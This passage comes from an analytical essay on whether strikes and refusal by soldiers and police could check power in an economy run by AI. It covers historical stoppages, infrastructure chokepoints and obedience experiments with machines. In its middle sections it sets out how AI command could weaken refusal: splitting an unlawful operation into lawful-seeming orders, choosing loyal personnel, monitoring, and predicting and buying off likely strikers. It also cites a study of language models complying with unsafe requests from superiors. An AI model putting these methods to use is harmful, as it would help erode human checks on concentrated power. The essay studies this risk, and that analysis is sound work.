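Computing is even easier to redirect than oil, since a company can move many tasks from one data centre to another within seconds. The chips and power equipment in those centres are more like coal, because they come from a few factories and take a long time to replace.

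### Seven stoppages

The table gives approximate figures for six well-known stoppages and one recent strike over robots.

| Stoppage | People | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German general strike, 1920 | Over 12 million | Under a week until the putsch collapsed | The elected government returned |
| British general strike, 1926 | 1.7 million, plus a million locked-out miners | 9 days | Unions gave up without concessions |
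| US air traffic controllers, 1981 | 13,000 | 2 days until the government began dismissing them | 11,000 lost their jobs |
| British miners, 1984–85 | 140,000 | Almost a year | Miners returned without an agreement |
| British fuel blockades, 2000 | 2,500 | About a week | Cuts in fuel tax two months later |
| US East Coast dockers, 2024 | 45,000 | 3 days | A 62 per cent raise over six years and limits on automation |
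| Hyundai workers in South Korea, 2026 | 39,600 union members | 60 hours, spread over several weeks | A raise, 500 new jobs and information about robots |

Numbers alone explain little here, since 2,500 people at fuel depots achieved more than 1.7 million in the general strike of 1926.

The German strike had a clear aim and an alternative government ready to return. On 13 March 1920, right-wing paramilitaries occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The ousted ministers escaped and called a general strike. Civil servants also refused to carry out the new government's orders, according to German History in Documents and Images, and the putsch had collapsed by 17 March. Spartacus Educational's *The Kapp Putsch* quotes the historian Richard Watt, who attributes the collapse partly to Kapp's "total incompetence". Lowmark's workers could repeat the strike, but they couldn't count on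 civil servants to refuse orders, because software would be doing those jobs and would carry out any orders the new chancellor could enter.

The strike also hurt the people who supported it. The artist Käthe Kollwitz wrote in her diary that students and schoolchildren were keeping the lights on in western Berlin, while her own working-class district was completely dark. Nor did the strike give workers control over the government it had saved. After Kapp fell, some workers stayed out to demand much wider changes, and the government used the army against them.

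Before both British defeats, the government had gained time to prepare. In July 1925 it avoided a coal strike by subsidising the industry for nine months, and it used that time to recruit volunteers and organise road transport. Food kept moving during the general strike that followed, and union leaders called it off after nine days. The miners stayed out until the autumn and had to accept longer hours and lower pay.

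In 1972, striking British miners won a large raise within seven weeks, after pickets stopped coal from reaching power stations. In 1981, Margaret Thatcher's government abandoned a plan to close pits because it didn't have enough coal to survive a long strike. It then built up stocks, so when the miners struck in March 1984, power stations could keep running for months. Most miners in Nottinghamshire also kept working, and the power stations burned more oil.

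A stock lasts much longer if some supplies still get through. A power company that has S units of fuel in stock, burns u a day and still receives r a day can continue for S/(u − r) days. If it has 6,000 units and burns 100 a day, it lasts 60 days without deliveries. If other mines and fuels cover 75 of the 100, it lasts 240 days. The miners who kept working may therefore have mattered as much as the stockpile.

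Air traffic control can't be stockpiled, so when US air traffic controllers went on strike under President Reagan, the government reduced the number of flights and used supervisors, non-striking controllers and military controllers. Most flights resumed within days. Reagan dismissed the strikers, who as federal employees had no legal right to strike, and training enough replacements took years.

The fuel protesters of 2000 were mostly farmers and self-employed lorry drivers, and few of them worked for an oil company. They stood outside refineries and depots, and many tanker drivers, out of sympathy or fear, wouldn't drive past them. Petrol stations held only a few days' supply, which panic buying soon used up. After about a week, the protesters gave the government 60 days to act and went home without an agreement.

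### Bargaining over machines

The American dockers had a stronger position than most because they could close every major port from Maine to Texas. They demanded a complete ban on automated cranes, gates and container trucks, according to ABC News' *Dockworkers join other unions in trying to fend off automation*. But the deal that ended their strike covered only pay. Brice (2024) reported in *The dockworkers' strike ends for now* that the two sides put off the argument about automation until January.

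The contract they then agreed to, which runs until 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. It lets ports introduce semi-automated cranes, but only if they guarantee jobs for dockers. This is the clearest case in the table of workers using a chokepoint to control a technology, and even here the dockers accepted some of the automation they had opposed.

Earlier deals over machines protected workers' jobs but not their bargaining power. ABC News recounts that in 1960, dockers on the American west coast accepted machinery in return for higher pay and a promise of no layoffs. American coal miners made a similar bargain. Existing members kept their jobs, but employers hired fewer new people and both unions shrank.

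Hyundai's workers have gone on strike before any humanoid robot has taken their jobs. The company owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid Atlas, and plans to use Atlas in an American factory from 2028. In a letter quoted in Reuters' *Hyundai Labor Union Sounds Alarm on Plan to Deploy Humanoid Robots* (2026), the South Korean union warned that "not a single robot" could enter the workplace without its agreement. The union began partial strikes on 15 July. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) described them as the first at the company over humanoids. On 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years.

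Industry sources put the loss at 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). If all 39,600 members took part for the full 60 hours, Hyundai lost nearly 1 million won (about $700) in sales per worker per hour. Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) gives a lower estimate of just over 1 trillion won. Both figures are for sales, some of which Hyundai may recover later.

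The union didn't get a veto over robots. Hyundai promised to share information about new technology and respond to changes jointly, and both sides agreed that robotics was essential to the company's survival. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal* reports that the company will also hire 500 technical workers and has dropped its damages claims against the union. Pay was a large part of the dispute too, so it doesn't show clearly how much workers would give up to keep robots out. Another difficulty for the union was that its members could stop factories in South Korea, but the first robots are going to Georgia.

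### The chokepoints of an AI economy

Lowmark's AI needs electricity every second, repairs every week and new chips every few years. The workers who provide these could all disrupt it by striking, but some strikes would take effect much faster than others.

Power workers could act fastest. A data centre typically has batteries that last for minutes and enough diesel for a day or two, after which it needs the grid or a fuel delivery. A general power cut would also stop hospitals and water pumps, which would turn much of the public against the strikers. But a large data centre often has its own substation, so grid workers might be able to cut power to the data centre alone. Some companies are installing gas turbines beside their data centres, which would shift some of their dependence from grid workers to the people who run pipelines and maintain turbines.

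A strike by repair technicians would take longer to have an effect. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained an AI model on 16,384 chips. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three needed significant work by staff. Nearly 250 of the interruptions came from problems with the chips or their memory. If each of these had permanently disabled one chip, Meta would have lost 1.5 per cent of its chips. If each had disabled a whole server of eight chips, it would have lost 12 per cent. Without repairs, an AI system might therefore decline over months, although a broken cooling system could shut down an entire hall much sooner.

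A construction strike would leave existing data centres running but delay new ones. Workers are currently in a good position to bargain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 81,000 openings for electricians a year between 2024 and 2034, although many will come from workers retiring or changing jobs. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated that American construction needed 349,000 extra workers in 2026. In 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that the American chip industry would lack 67,000 workers by 2030, including 26,400 technicians. Trade groups have an interest in making shortages look large because they want governments to pay for training.

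A finished data centre needs perhaps a hundred workers, compared with thousands during construction. Those hundred are harder to do without than any hundred builders, but buying them off would cost much less than buying off the whole construction workforce.

Chip plants are among the most automated factories in the world, but they still need workers. In April 2026, more than 40,000 Samsung workers attended a rally, and night-shift output at the company's chip plants fell by 58 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung chip workers vote to accept $340,000 average bonus*. The union then announced an 18-day strike. Engadget's *Samsung union suspends strike after reaching tentative deal on bonuses* reports that nearly 48,000 workers were due to join, and that South Korea's labour minister mediated.

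The prime minister had put the direct losses at up to 1 trillion won, but said the total could reach 100 trillion if Samsung had to scrap chips already in production. Part-finished chips can't be stored until work resumes. The company settled 90 minutes before the strike was due to start, and its chip workers are due an average bonus of about $340,000.

Samsung's semiconductor workers got much of their leverage from AI. Jacobs explains in *Samsung averts strike with $340,000 bonuses for semiconductor workers* that demand for AI hardware had made memory scarce and raised the chip division's quarterly profit 48-fold. The workers demanded a share of that profit and did not ask for a say in how anyone uses AI.

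Leverage also depends on whether workers have organised. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so its technicians have at least as much structural power as Samsung's, but they have long lacked a strong union.

Closing even a very narrow chokepoint may have little effect at first. Most of the world's high-purity quartz for chipmaking comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene halted the mines there in September 2024, but they began reopening within weeks, and chipmakers had enough in stock to avoid serious shortages. A strike of the same length would probably have achieved little.

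Ports matter less for chips, which are light and valuable enough to travel by air. Transformers and large generators usually go by sea, and buyers already wait years for some of them. Dockers could therefore delay an AI company's expansion, though they would have trouble interrupting its current work.

### What AI management could change

Much of what governments and companies did to survive strikes was planning, and AI could do that work. Almost all the evidence comes from human planners, so it shows which methods work but not how much better AI would be at them.

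AI could help firms forecast labour action. In 2020, Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, a supermarket chain owned by Amazon, scored its stores on the risk that staff would form a union, using data such as staff turnover and racial diversity. It is unclear whether the scores predicted anything. Unions often announce strikes in advance, as Samsung's union did, so forecasts would help most against unofficial action. An AI system with access to a firm's records could also improve on Perrone's tables by identifying the individual workers whose absence would most disrupt the firm in a given week.

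The British coal stocks are strong evidence that stockpiling works. In 2024, many American importers also brought in goods early because they expected the dock strike. AI could work out more precisely what to store and where, but someone would still have to pay for the storage.

Goods can also be rerouted, though this adds expense or delay. Some importers switched to west coast ports in 2024. After attacks on shipping in the Red Sea began in late 2023, many ships went around Africa, which added about ten days to the journey between Asia and northern Europe. Computing is much easier to reroute. Google already moves some flexible tasks between data centres to use cleaner electricity, and the same method could move them away from a strike.

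Employers can also settle with the workers they fear most. In 1984, Thatcher's government helped secure a better pay offer for railway workers so they wouldn't strike alongside the miners. Samsung's deal had a similar effect, though the company may not have intended it. Some memory-chip workers stood to receive 600 million won, compared with 6 million for people who made phones and televisions. About 18,000 members then left the largest union, which lost its majority, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026).

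But dividing workers can create new problems. Tom's Hardware reports that resentment led to slowdowns in Samsung's packaging and testing division, which finishes the memory for AI chips. A planner that had counted only the best-placed workers would have missed this. The government may also limit such deals in future. Kwon (2026), in *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"*, reports that under new labour ministry guidance, bonuses tied to a fixed share of profits can't be grounds for an industrial dispute.

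The evidence that AI can help replace strikers is weaker than the evidence for its other uses. In small trials, AI guidance has helped beginners with short tasks, but nobody has shown that it can turn a beginner into an air traffic controller or a high-voltage technician in weeks.

However, efficient systems are often easier to halt. At Lowmark's depot, deliveries failed only if more than 30 of the 100 drivers went on strike. Suppose AI improves the routes so that the depot needs only 60 drivers, and the depot then cuts its staff to 62 to save money. With 10 replacements still available, deliveries fail if more than 12 drivers strike, which is about a fifth of the staff, compared with nearly a third before.

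Shared software is another weakness. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and staff had to restart many of the machines by hand. If those staff had been on strike, the disruption would have lasted much longer. The update was ordinary software, but a country that ran most of its offices on a few AI systems would be exposed to similar failures.

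Competition pushes firms to run with few spare workers and little stock, and good strike forecasts could make that safer. Suppose spare drivers and goods cost a firm £1 million a year and would save it £20 million in a strike. Keeping them all year is worthwhile only if the chance of a strike that year is above 5 per cent. If software could reliably detect a strike three months ahead, the firm could pay for them for only those three months, spending £250,000 to save the £20 million.

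Strikers would then need surprise, which is hard to achieve twice. The fuel protesters of 2000 had no union and organised quickly by mobile phone, so the government had little warning. By the time their 60-day deadline ran out in November, ministers had made emergency plans for fuel deliveries and announced tax cuts. When the protesters tried again, far fewer people turned up and the petrol stations stayed open.

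## Whether soldiers and police would obey AI-run chains of command

A government that can't wait out a strike can send police to clear the depot gates and soldiers to drive the tankers. In Lowmark, the police and soldiers are still people and may refuse to go.

### The two security checks

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which police, intelligence services and armies keep a government connected to its people. First, the government can't badly mistreat its own forces or the part of the population they come from, because the forces could overthrow it or let someone else do so. Second, the forces can refuse particular orders, either as whole organisations or as individuals.

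Without robots, the threat of overthrow largely remains, but it mainly protects soldiers. Lowmark's government could keep its soldiers content and neglect everyone else, much as oil states do. Police and soldiers could still protect former clerks and striking drivers by refusing orders to act against them.

AI could enter the chain of command in three ways:

- A human commander asks AI for advice and then decides.
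- AI writes the orders, and a human officer signs them and passes them on.
- AI gives orders in its own name.

Lowmark's officers mostly sign what the software has written. A constable there, like the bailiff sent to Northgate's depot, can't tell how much of an order his superintendent has read.

### When soldiers refuse and when they obey

Political scientists call it defection when soldiers or police refuse orders, stand aside or change sides. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan thought defection was an important reason for the difference. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more people from more parts of society, so soldiers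 were more likely to know someone in the crowd.

Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the count left out many campaigns and classed some as nonviolent even though protesters had rioted or thrown stones. The explanation is also open to doubt, because soldiers sometimes desert a government that already looks finished, and defection is then partly a result of the campaign's success. The success rate has fallen too. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010.

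Individual cases show more clearly how refusal happens. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, where some 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting. The local party official in charge phoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership, promised to call back, but before he did, the official told the forces to hold back and the march passed.

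In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent special forces to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the legislators out. One general said he hadn't passed the order on, and a colonel said he had told reinforcements to wait at a bridge. Within about three hours of the declaration, 190 legislators had met and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited citizens' resistance and the half-hearted way soldiers and police had carried out their duties.

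In Madagascar, soldiers broke with the government more openly. After more than two weeks of protests over water and power cuts, soldiers from the CAPSAT unit urged the security forces on 11 October 2025 to refuse orders to shoot, then joined the crowds in the capital. CAPSAT had helped put the president in office in 2009. He now fled, and one of the unit's colonels took power on 14 October, so the protesters got rid of a government without gaining much control over the next one.

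Refusal did not stop the crackdown in Beijing in 1989. Crowds blocked the first troops in May, and Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army near the capital, refused to lead his men against the protesters. The Communist Party imprisoned him and brought in units from several other regions. These troops shot their way into the city on the night of 3 June, killing at least hundreds of people. Iran's forces also obeyed when protests spread across the country in January 2026, and no major unit changed sides. The government acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups counted many more.

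Ties to the crowd help explain these outcomes. Many of the men in Leipzig lived there, whereas many of the soldiers in Beijing came from far away. Iran relied heavily on the Revolutionary Guards and their volunteer militia, which select members for loyalty and reward them for it.

Soldiers' expectations about what other units would do mattered too. Xu's refusal didn't spread, and soldiers who arrived in June could see other armies moving in alongside them. Iran's government cut off the internet, which made it hard to find out whether other units had refused. CAPSAT's soldiers, by contrast, announced their decision on video. Punishment also differed. Xu spent five years in prison, while the South Korean colonel became a witness against his president.

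A clear order can make refusal easier or harder. An order to drag legislators out of parliament is so plainly illegal that it gives an officer a reason to refuse. In Leipzig, local officials had no clear order, which left them free to do nothing. Soldiers probably find it hardest to refuse an order that is precise, arrives on time and looks lawful, and AI would be very good at writing such orders.

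In Leipzig and Seoul, the outcome depended on people between the leader and the troops. They waited for a call, withheld an instruction or stopped a convoy at a bridge, and few privates had to disobey anyone. An AI-run headquarters would answer every call and could send instructions directly to every squad. CAPSAT is relevant because much of its work is personnel administration and technical services, which are among the first military jobs that cognitive automation would reduce.

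### How sure a soldier has to be

A simple calculation shows how these influences combine. Suppose a soldier receives an order to clear a square. If he refuses and the government survives, he suffers a punishment, F. If he obeys, he bears the distress of what he has done, M, and if the government then falls, he also faces a penalty, T, for having obeyed. Let p be his estimate of the chance that enough others refuse to bring the government down. Refusing costs him (1 − p)F on average and obeying costs M + pT, so he refuses only if:

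p > (F − M)/(F + T)

The values in the table are invented.

| Situation | F | M | T | Refuses if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers in the square | 10 | 2 | 4 | 57% |
| His neighbours in the square | 10 | 6 | 4 | 29% |
| He only has to close a road nearby | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 68% |
| Software notices every refusal | 20 | 2 | 4 | 75% |
| Software keeps records that a later court could use | 20 | 2 | 12 | 56% |

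AI could therefore discourage refusal without robots, by giving soldiers smaller tasks or by making punishment more certain. However, as the last row shows, a system that records every refusal also records every act of obedience, so a soldier who expects the records to survive has more to fear from a change of government. A government could reduce that fear by promising to delete the records, if soldiers believed the promise.

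Each refusal that other soldiers hear about raises p, which the calculation treats as fixed. Refusal could therefore spread among soldiers as suddenly as defiance of the courts could, so a ruler has much to gain from hiding the first refusal.

### Experiments on obeying machines

No experiment has tested whether soldiers or police would fire on a crowd if software ordered them to. Psychologists have tested whether people obey machines in milder situations, usually with methods that Stanley Milgram developed in the 1960s. Milgram told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In one version, according to the British Psychological Society, 26 of 40 people continued to the highest level, two steps beyond a button labelled "Danger: severe shock".

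Milgram's subjects may not have been following orders in the usual sense. When someone hesitated, the experimenter worked through four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, cites the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, who pointed out that only the last phrase was a direct order and that nobody who heard it continued. They argue that people went on because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific purpose. *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* notes that later studies have not always found that greater identification produces greater obedience.

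Researchers at the University of Manitoba tested obedience with a tedious task instead of electric shocks. They asked people to rename computer files for 80 minutes, told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked, and then pressed them to continue when they tried to leave. According to the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), 86 per cent worked to the end when a man in a lab coat gave the orders, compared with 46 per cent when a child-voiced robot 58 centimetres tall did. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises. Some said afterwards that they had kept working even though they thought it might be broken.

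*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended this work to other machines. A disc-shaped robot kept 38 per cent of people at the task and a computer server with lights and sounds kept 50 per cent, but the groups were small and the researchers found no effect of the machine's form. The authority people attributed to the machine seemed to matter more. This is relevant to Lowmark, where the software has no body.

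*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) tested obedience to robots with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, who searched blurred radar images for hostile vehicles while a coach urged them to keep practising. After first asking to stop, they continued for about 28 minutes for a human coach but only 8 to 11 minutes for a robot. They continued no longer for a robot about six feet tall than for a small one. In a similar study, sixty civilians continued for about 22 minutes for a human and 10 for a robot, so military training made no obvious difference to how people responded to the robots.

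The cadets' human coach was a fourth-year cadet, and most of the participants were probably in their first year. Part of her advantage may therefore have come from seniority. A government could formally give software a senior rank, but people might not see it as senior.

Two other experiments found no difference between obedience to people and obedience to machines. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated a shortened version of Milgram's procedure with 20 people under a professor and 20 under a robot. In each group, 18 of the 20 pressed all ten buttons, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. With so few people, the true rate for the robot could be from roughly 70 to almost 99 per cent. And because nearly everyone obeyed the professor, the experiment can't show whether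 people would stop obeying the robot sooner than him in a longer or harsher test.

The larger experiment, reported in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), tested 977 Americans online. Each started with 20 coins worth 10 cents apiece, lost one every second, and could stop the clock at any time and keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a sign changed, which cost them 12 coins. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. When ChatGPT had set the rule, 64.3 per cent followed it, compared with 63.9 per cent when another user of the website had set it.

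The result suggests that many people follow a rule mainly because it is a rule, whoever wrote it. It doesn't show that people would treat ChatGPT like a superior officer, because the other user was a stranger with no rank. Participants were more likely to comply if they believed others did and would disapprove of a violation. A soldier who believes his whole company will obey is in a similar position, with far more at stake.

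The experiments suggest that an AI giving orders in its own name would get a good deal of obedience, but usually less than a person would. In every experiment, a university run by people had set up the machine and vouched for it. The results for human authority may be a better guide to Lowmark, because its constables see a superintendent's name on the order. A government that wanted obedience would have good reason to keep a human officer's name on its orders.

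### Advice, target lists and review

The superintendent who signs is a check only if she examines what the software has written. Researchers call it automation bias when people rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion when they reject good advice because it came from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both aversion to AI and over-reliance on it. People had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an algorithm. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. How much people deferred also depended on the difficulty of the task and on how competent the adviser was said to be.

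Officers may be better at judging an algorithm's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to misjudge the algorithm's advice. Their training may explain this, but the study can't prove it, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The task was also part of a survey that took a median of 12 minutes and put nobody in danger.

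More accurate software could undo some of the benefit of training. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A superintendent who has checked 500 good orders has little reason to doubt the next one. Rejecting the software can also be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although, as Kahn and colleagues recount, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. Such mistakes give armies a legitimate reason to discourage officers from overruling machines.

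The best-known dispute about human review concerns Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to search for suspected militants. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. They said they had often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

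The Israeli military denied this. It said it had no AI system that identified militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently under its rules and international law. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the level of confidence human commanders chose to accept, citing later reporting in *The Washington Post*.

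These accounts conflict on how long officers spent on each name, but they agree that people approved the strikes, and none describes officers refusing in large numbers because a machine had suggested the name. Time pressure alone could weaken review. One person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need roughly 18 years of full-time work at an hour each. An army that wants to review such a long list carefully has to employ many more reviewers or act on fewer names.

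Evidence from target lists applies only partly to policing. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one military system often don't carry over to another. An analyst who approves a strike on a declared enemy he sees only on a screen is in a very different position from a constable who faces a neighbour. But some of the systems they describe would be useful in either setting. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for example, combines data from satellites, radar and social media, and lets users ask questions about it in plain English. If such a system reported that a peaceful march was armed, Lowmark's superintendent might have no other source to check it against.

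### What AI command could do to refusal

Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order only if they recognise that it is unlawful. In a survey of 818 active-duty American troops, UMass Amherst (2025) found that 80 per cent understood their duty to uphold the constitution and humanitarian law even when ordered to violate them. *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (Asia Times, 2025) reports that just over 40 per cent named specific orders they would feel bound to disobey. The most common answer was harming civilians, given by 26 per cent, and others mentioned torturing prisoners or harming fellow troops.

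In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the laboratory that ran the survey, says that whether soldiers would actually disobey is a "murkier" question. The examples are also all acts that a soldier would know he was committing.

AI could split such an act into separate orders. Suppose Lowmark's government wants to remove the leaders of an electricians' strike. The software orders one patrol to close a road for an hour and another to bring in a man for questioning about an unpaid fine. A third drives a van to an address, and a fourth guards a building without knowing who is inside. Each order is lawful or close to it, and only the software has the full plan. Milgram tested a similar division of tasks in one version of his experiment. When volunteers did a minor task while someone else pressed the shock switch, 37 of 40 continued to the end.

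People have divided up such work for centuries, but someone had to plan it, and the planners could tell others about it. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit using the Maven Smart System, which helps find and select targets, needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If each person in an operation independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of refusing or warning the public, the chance that at least one of n people does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 86 per cent for 2,000 people and 2 per cent for 20.

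Software could also choose which soldiers and police carry out each order. China's leaders had to move whole armies across the country to find soldiers without ties to Beijing. A system with access to addresses, family records and messages could pick the police officers least likely to know anyone involved in each task. It could leave officers whose obedience was in doubt on traffic duty without telling them why.

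Monitoring would make quiet disobedience harder. When Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of participants gave the highest shock, and some gave weaker shocks than they reported. An officer wearing a camera can't easily claim that he searched a house he only walked past. Location tracking would have shown immediately that the South Korean colonel's convoy had stopped, though he might have stopped it anyway.

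AI could also reduce open disagreement among leaders, which soldiers often need to see before they will refuse orders. In another version of Milgram's experiment, two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue, and no participant went on to the highest shock. Parliament told Yoon's soldiers that martial law was over. If the same few AI systems advise Lowmark's army, courts and parliament, those institutions may rarely contradict one another in public.

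However, the AI itself could refuse. Forethought recommends that developers build systems that obey the law and won't assist a coup, and that armies buy their AI from several companies. Software that wouldn't draft an unlawful order could be a stronger check than a clerk who is too frightened to refuse. But Forethought imagines a military system trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without being told clearly which comes first, and expects that it would sometimes carry out illegal orders.

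A government that replaced its staff officers with AI couldn't assume that the AI would be as willing to object as they were. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes an early experiment, published in July 2026, in which language models played managers and employees or principals and teachers. The models in junior roles were easier to persuade and more likely to go along with unsafe requests from their superiors. However, these were conversations between role-playing programs, and developers could train military systems differently.

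### Orders without a human author

People may be less likely to obey commands that aren't backed by someone they trust. Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat found in 2021 that a robot persuaded people to change their answers more often when it acted as a peer than when it controlled their rewards and penalties. People may resent a machine that gives orders more than one that offers help. If so, AI would have more influence advising a general than replacing one.

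Distrust of AI commanders would also give reluctant soldiers an excuse. A sergeant who doesn't want to clear protesters from a square could say the order looked like an error or a hack, and ask for a human to confirm it. This request would be hard to call mutiny, and answering it might take hours if few humans were left at headquarters. The excuse would be more convincing if the system had already made a known mistake, such as sending a patrol to the wrong house.

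American military law favours a sergeant who refuses an order from software, because it mostly punishes disobedience to a superior officer or another member of the armed forces. A legislature could change this, but it would be simpler to have a human officer sign each order. That officer could then refuse, and soldiers could demand to hear from her. Her power to refuse is real only if she has the time and staff to find out what she is signing. An army could protect that power by giving her a separate source of intelligence and requiring her to explain in her own words any order to use force.

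Even so, soldiers and police can refuse only the orders they receive, and gradual disempowerment may require very few unusual ones. In Leipzig and Seoul, soldiers faced a sudden demand to use force against people who were openly resisting. Lowmark's citizens lose influence through budgets, loan decisions and draft laws, while the police go on investigating burglaries and directing traffic. Their ability to refuse would still discourage a massacre, but it doesn't affect a budget that they are never asked to enforce.

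## Whether workers would notice and act together

Lowmark's citizens could resist a budget even if nobody orders soldiers to enforce it. They could vote out the ministers who signed it, and electricians could threaten to cut the power. But if one electrician stays home in protest, a colleague covers her shift. Her leverage matters only if enough others use theirs at the same time. They have to notice what they are losing, want to stop it and expect one another to act.

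### Free riding

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people who share an interest often fail to pursue it. Suppose a strike by Lowmark's 1,000 electricians would win each of them £2,000, including any who kept working, and that each striker would lose £500 in pay. If all of them strike and win, each is £1,500 better off. But if one electrician's support raises the chance of winning by only one percentage point, striking gains her an average of £20 and loses her £500. She does better by working while the others strike, and the same is true for each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

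Olson thought small groups could overcome the free-rider problem more easily, because each person gains more from helping and the others notice who doesn't help. Large groups usually need compulsion or rewards that only members receive, such as strike pay. If automation leaves a mine with only 20 workers, they may find it easier to organise, though they would also be easier to bribe.

Efforts to preserve human influence over institutions are especially vulnerable to free riding. Everyone would benefit if the electricians forced the government to keep people in charge, but only the electricians would lose pay by striking. A raise at least goes to the workers who bargain for it. This may help explain why Samsung's chip workers demanded a share of the profits from AI rather than a say in how anyone uses it.

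### Knowing what others know

Some people want to join a protest, but only if it is large enough, unlike free riders, who would rather stay at home even if everyone else turned out. *Elevating Common Knowledge*, by the political scientist Chwe (2015), gives the example of millions of people who would each march if a million others did. They may all march or all stay at home, because either outcome would match what everyone expected.

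To get workers to march, an organiser has to create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about the march, knows that the others know about it, and so on. Chwe describes a study in a Mexican village of a radio soap opera that opposed violence against women. Attitudes changed when the village played it over a loudspeaker or at meetings, but not significantly among people who heard it alone at home.

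*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, 2014) tested the idea more directly. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try for a larger one they would get only if a partner joined in. They took the risk far more often when the opportunity was common knowledge than when each knew about it only privately.

AI management could keep workers apart without hiding anything from them. Suppose software tells each of Lowmark's drivers through an earpiece that breaks will be five minutes shorter. Each driver knows about the change but can't be sure that the others got the same message or are angry about it. A notice on the depot wall would give them the same information and let them see one another's reactions.

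### Ten workers and one gap

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed how much can depend on a single person. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will. Suppose ten workers at a Lowmark substation each have a different threshold, from 0 to 9. The worker with threshold 0 strikes whatever the others do. Her walkout is enough for the worker with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the next, and so on until all ten are on strike.

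Now suppose the worker whose threshold was 1 takes out a mortgage and wants to see two others strike first. The first worker walks out and nobody follows. Nine of the ten are as willing to strike as before, but the strike has shrunk from ten people to one.

Granovetter also gave a general rule. Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then:

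r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

A tiny change in the mix of attitudes can decide how far a strike spreads. In a group of 100 workers, each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be striking before that worker joins. The strike stops growing when the number of workers whose thresholds have been met equals the number already striking, or F(r) = r. If the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, the strike stops at about four people. If the standard deviation is 13, nearly everyone joins, even though the average threshold is the same.

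Workers at a depot may be unhappy even if none of them strike. An employer can prevent a strike without satisfying most of them, as long as it stops the first few from prompting the rest to join. Software with access to workers' messages and finances might predict who would strike second and offer her a raise or a different shift. Its predictions would often be wrong, because workers' thresholds for joining a strike change with the news and their moods. A union could use the same reasoning to decide whom to persuade, but Lowmark's employers would have far more data.

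### Hidden opposition

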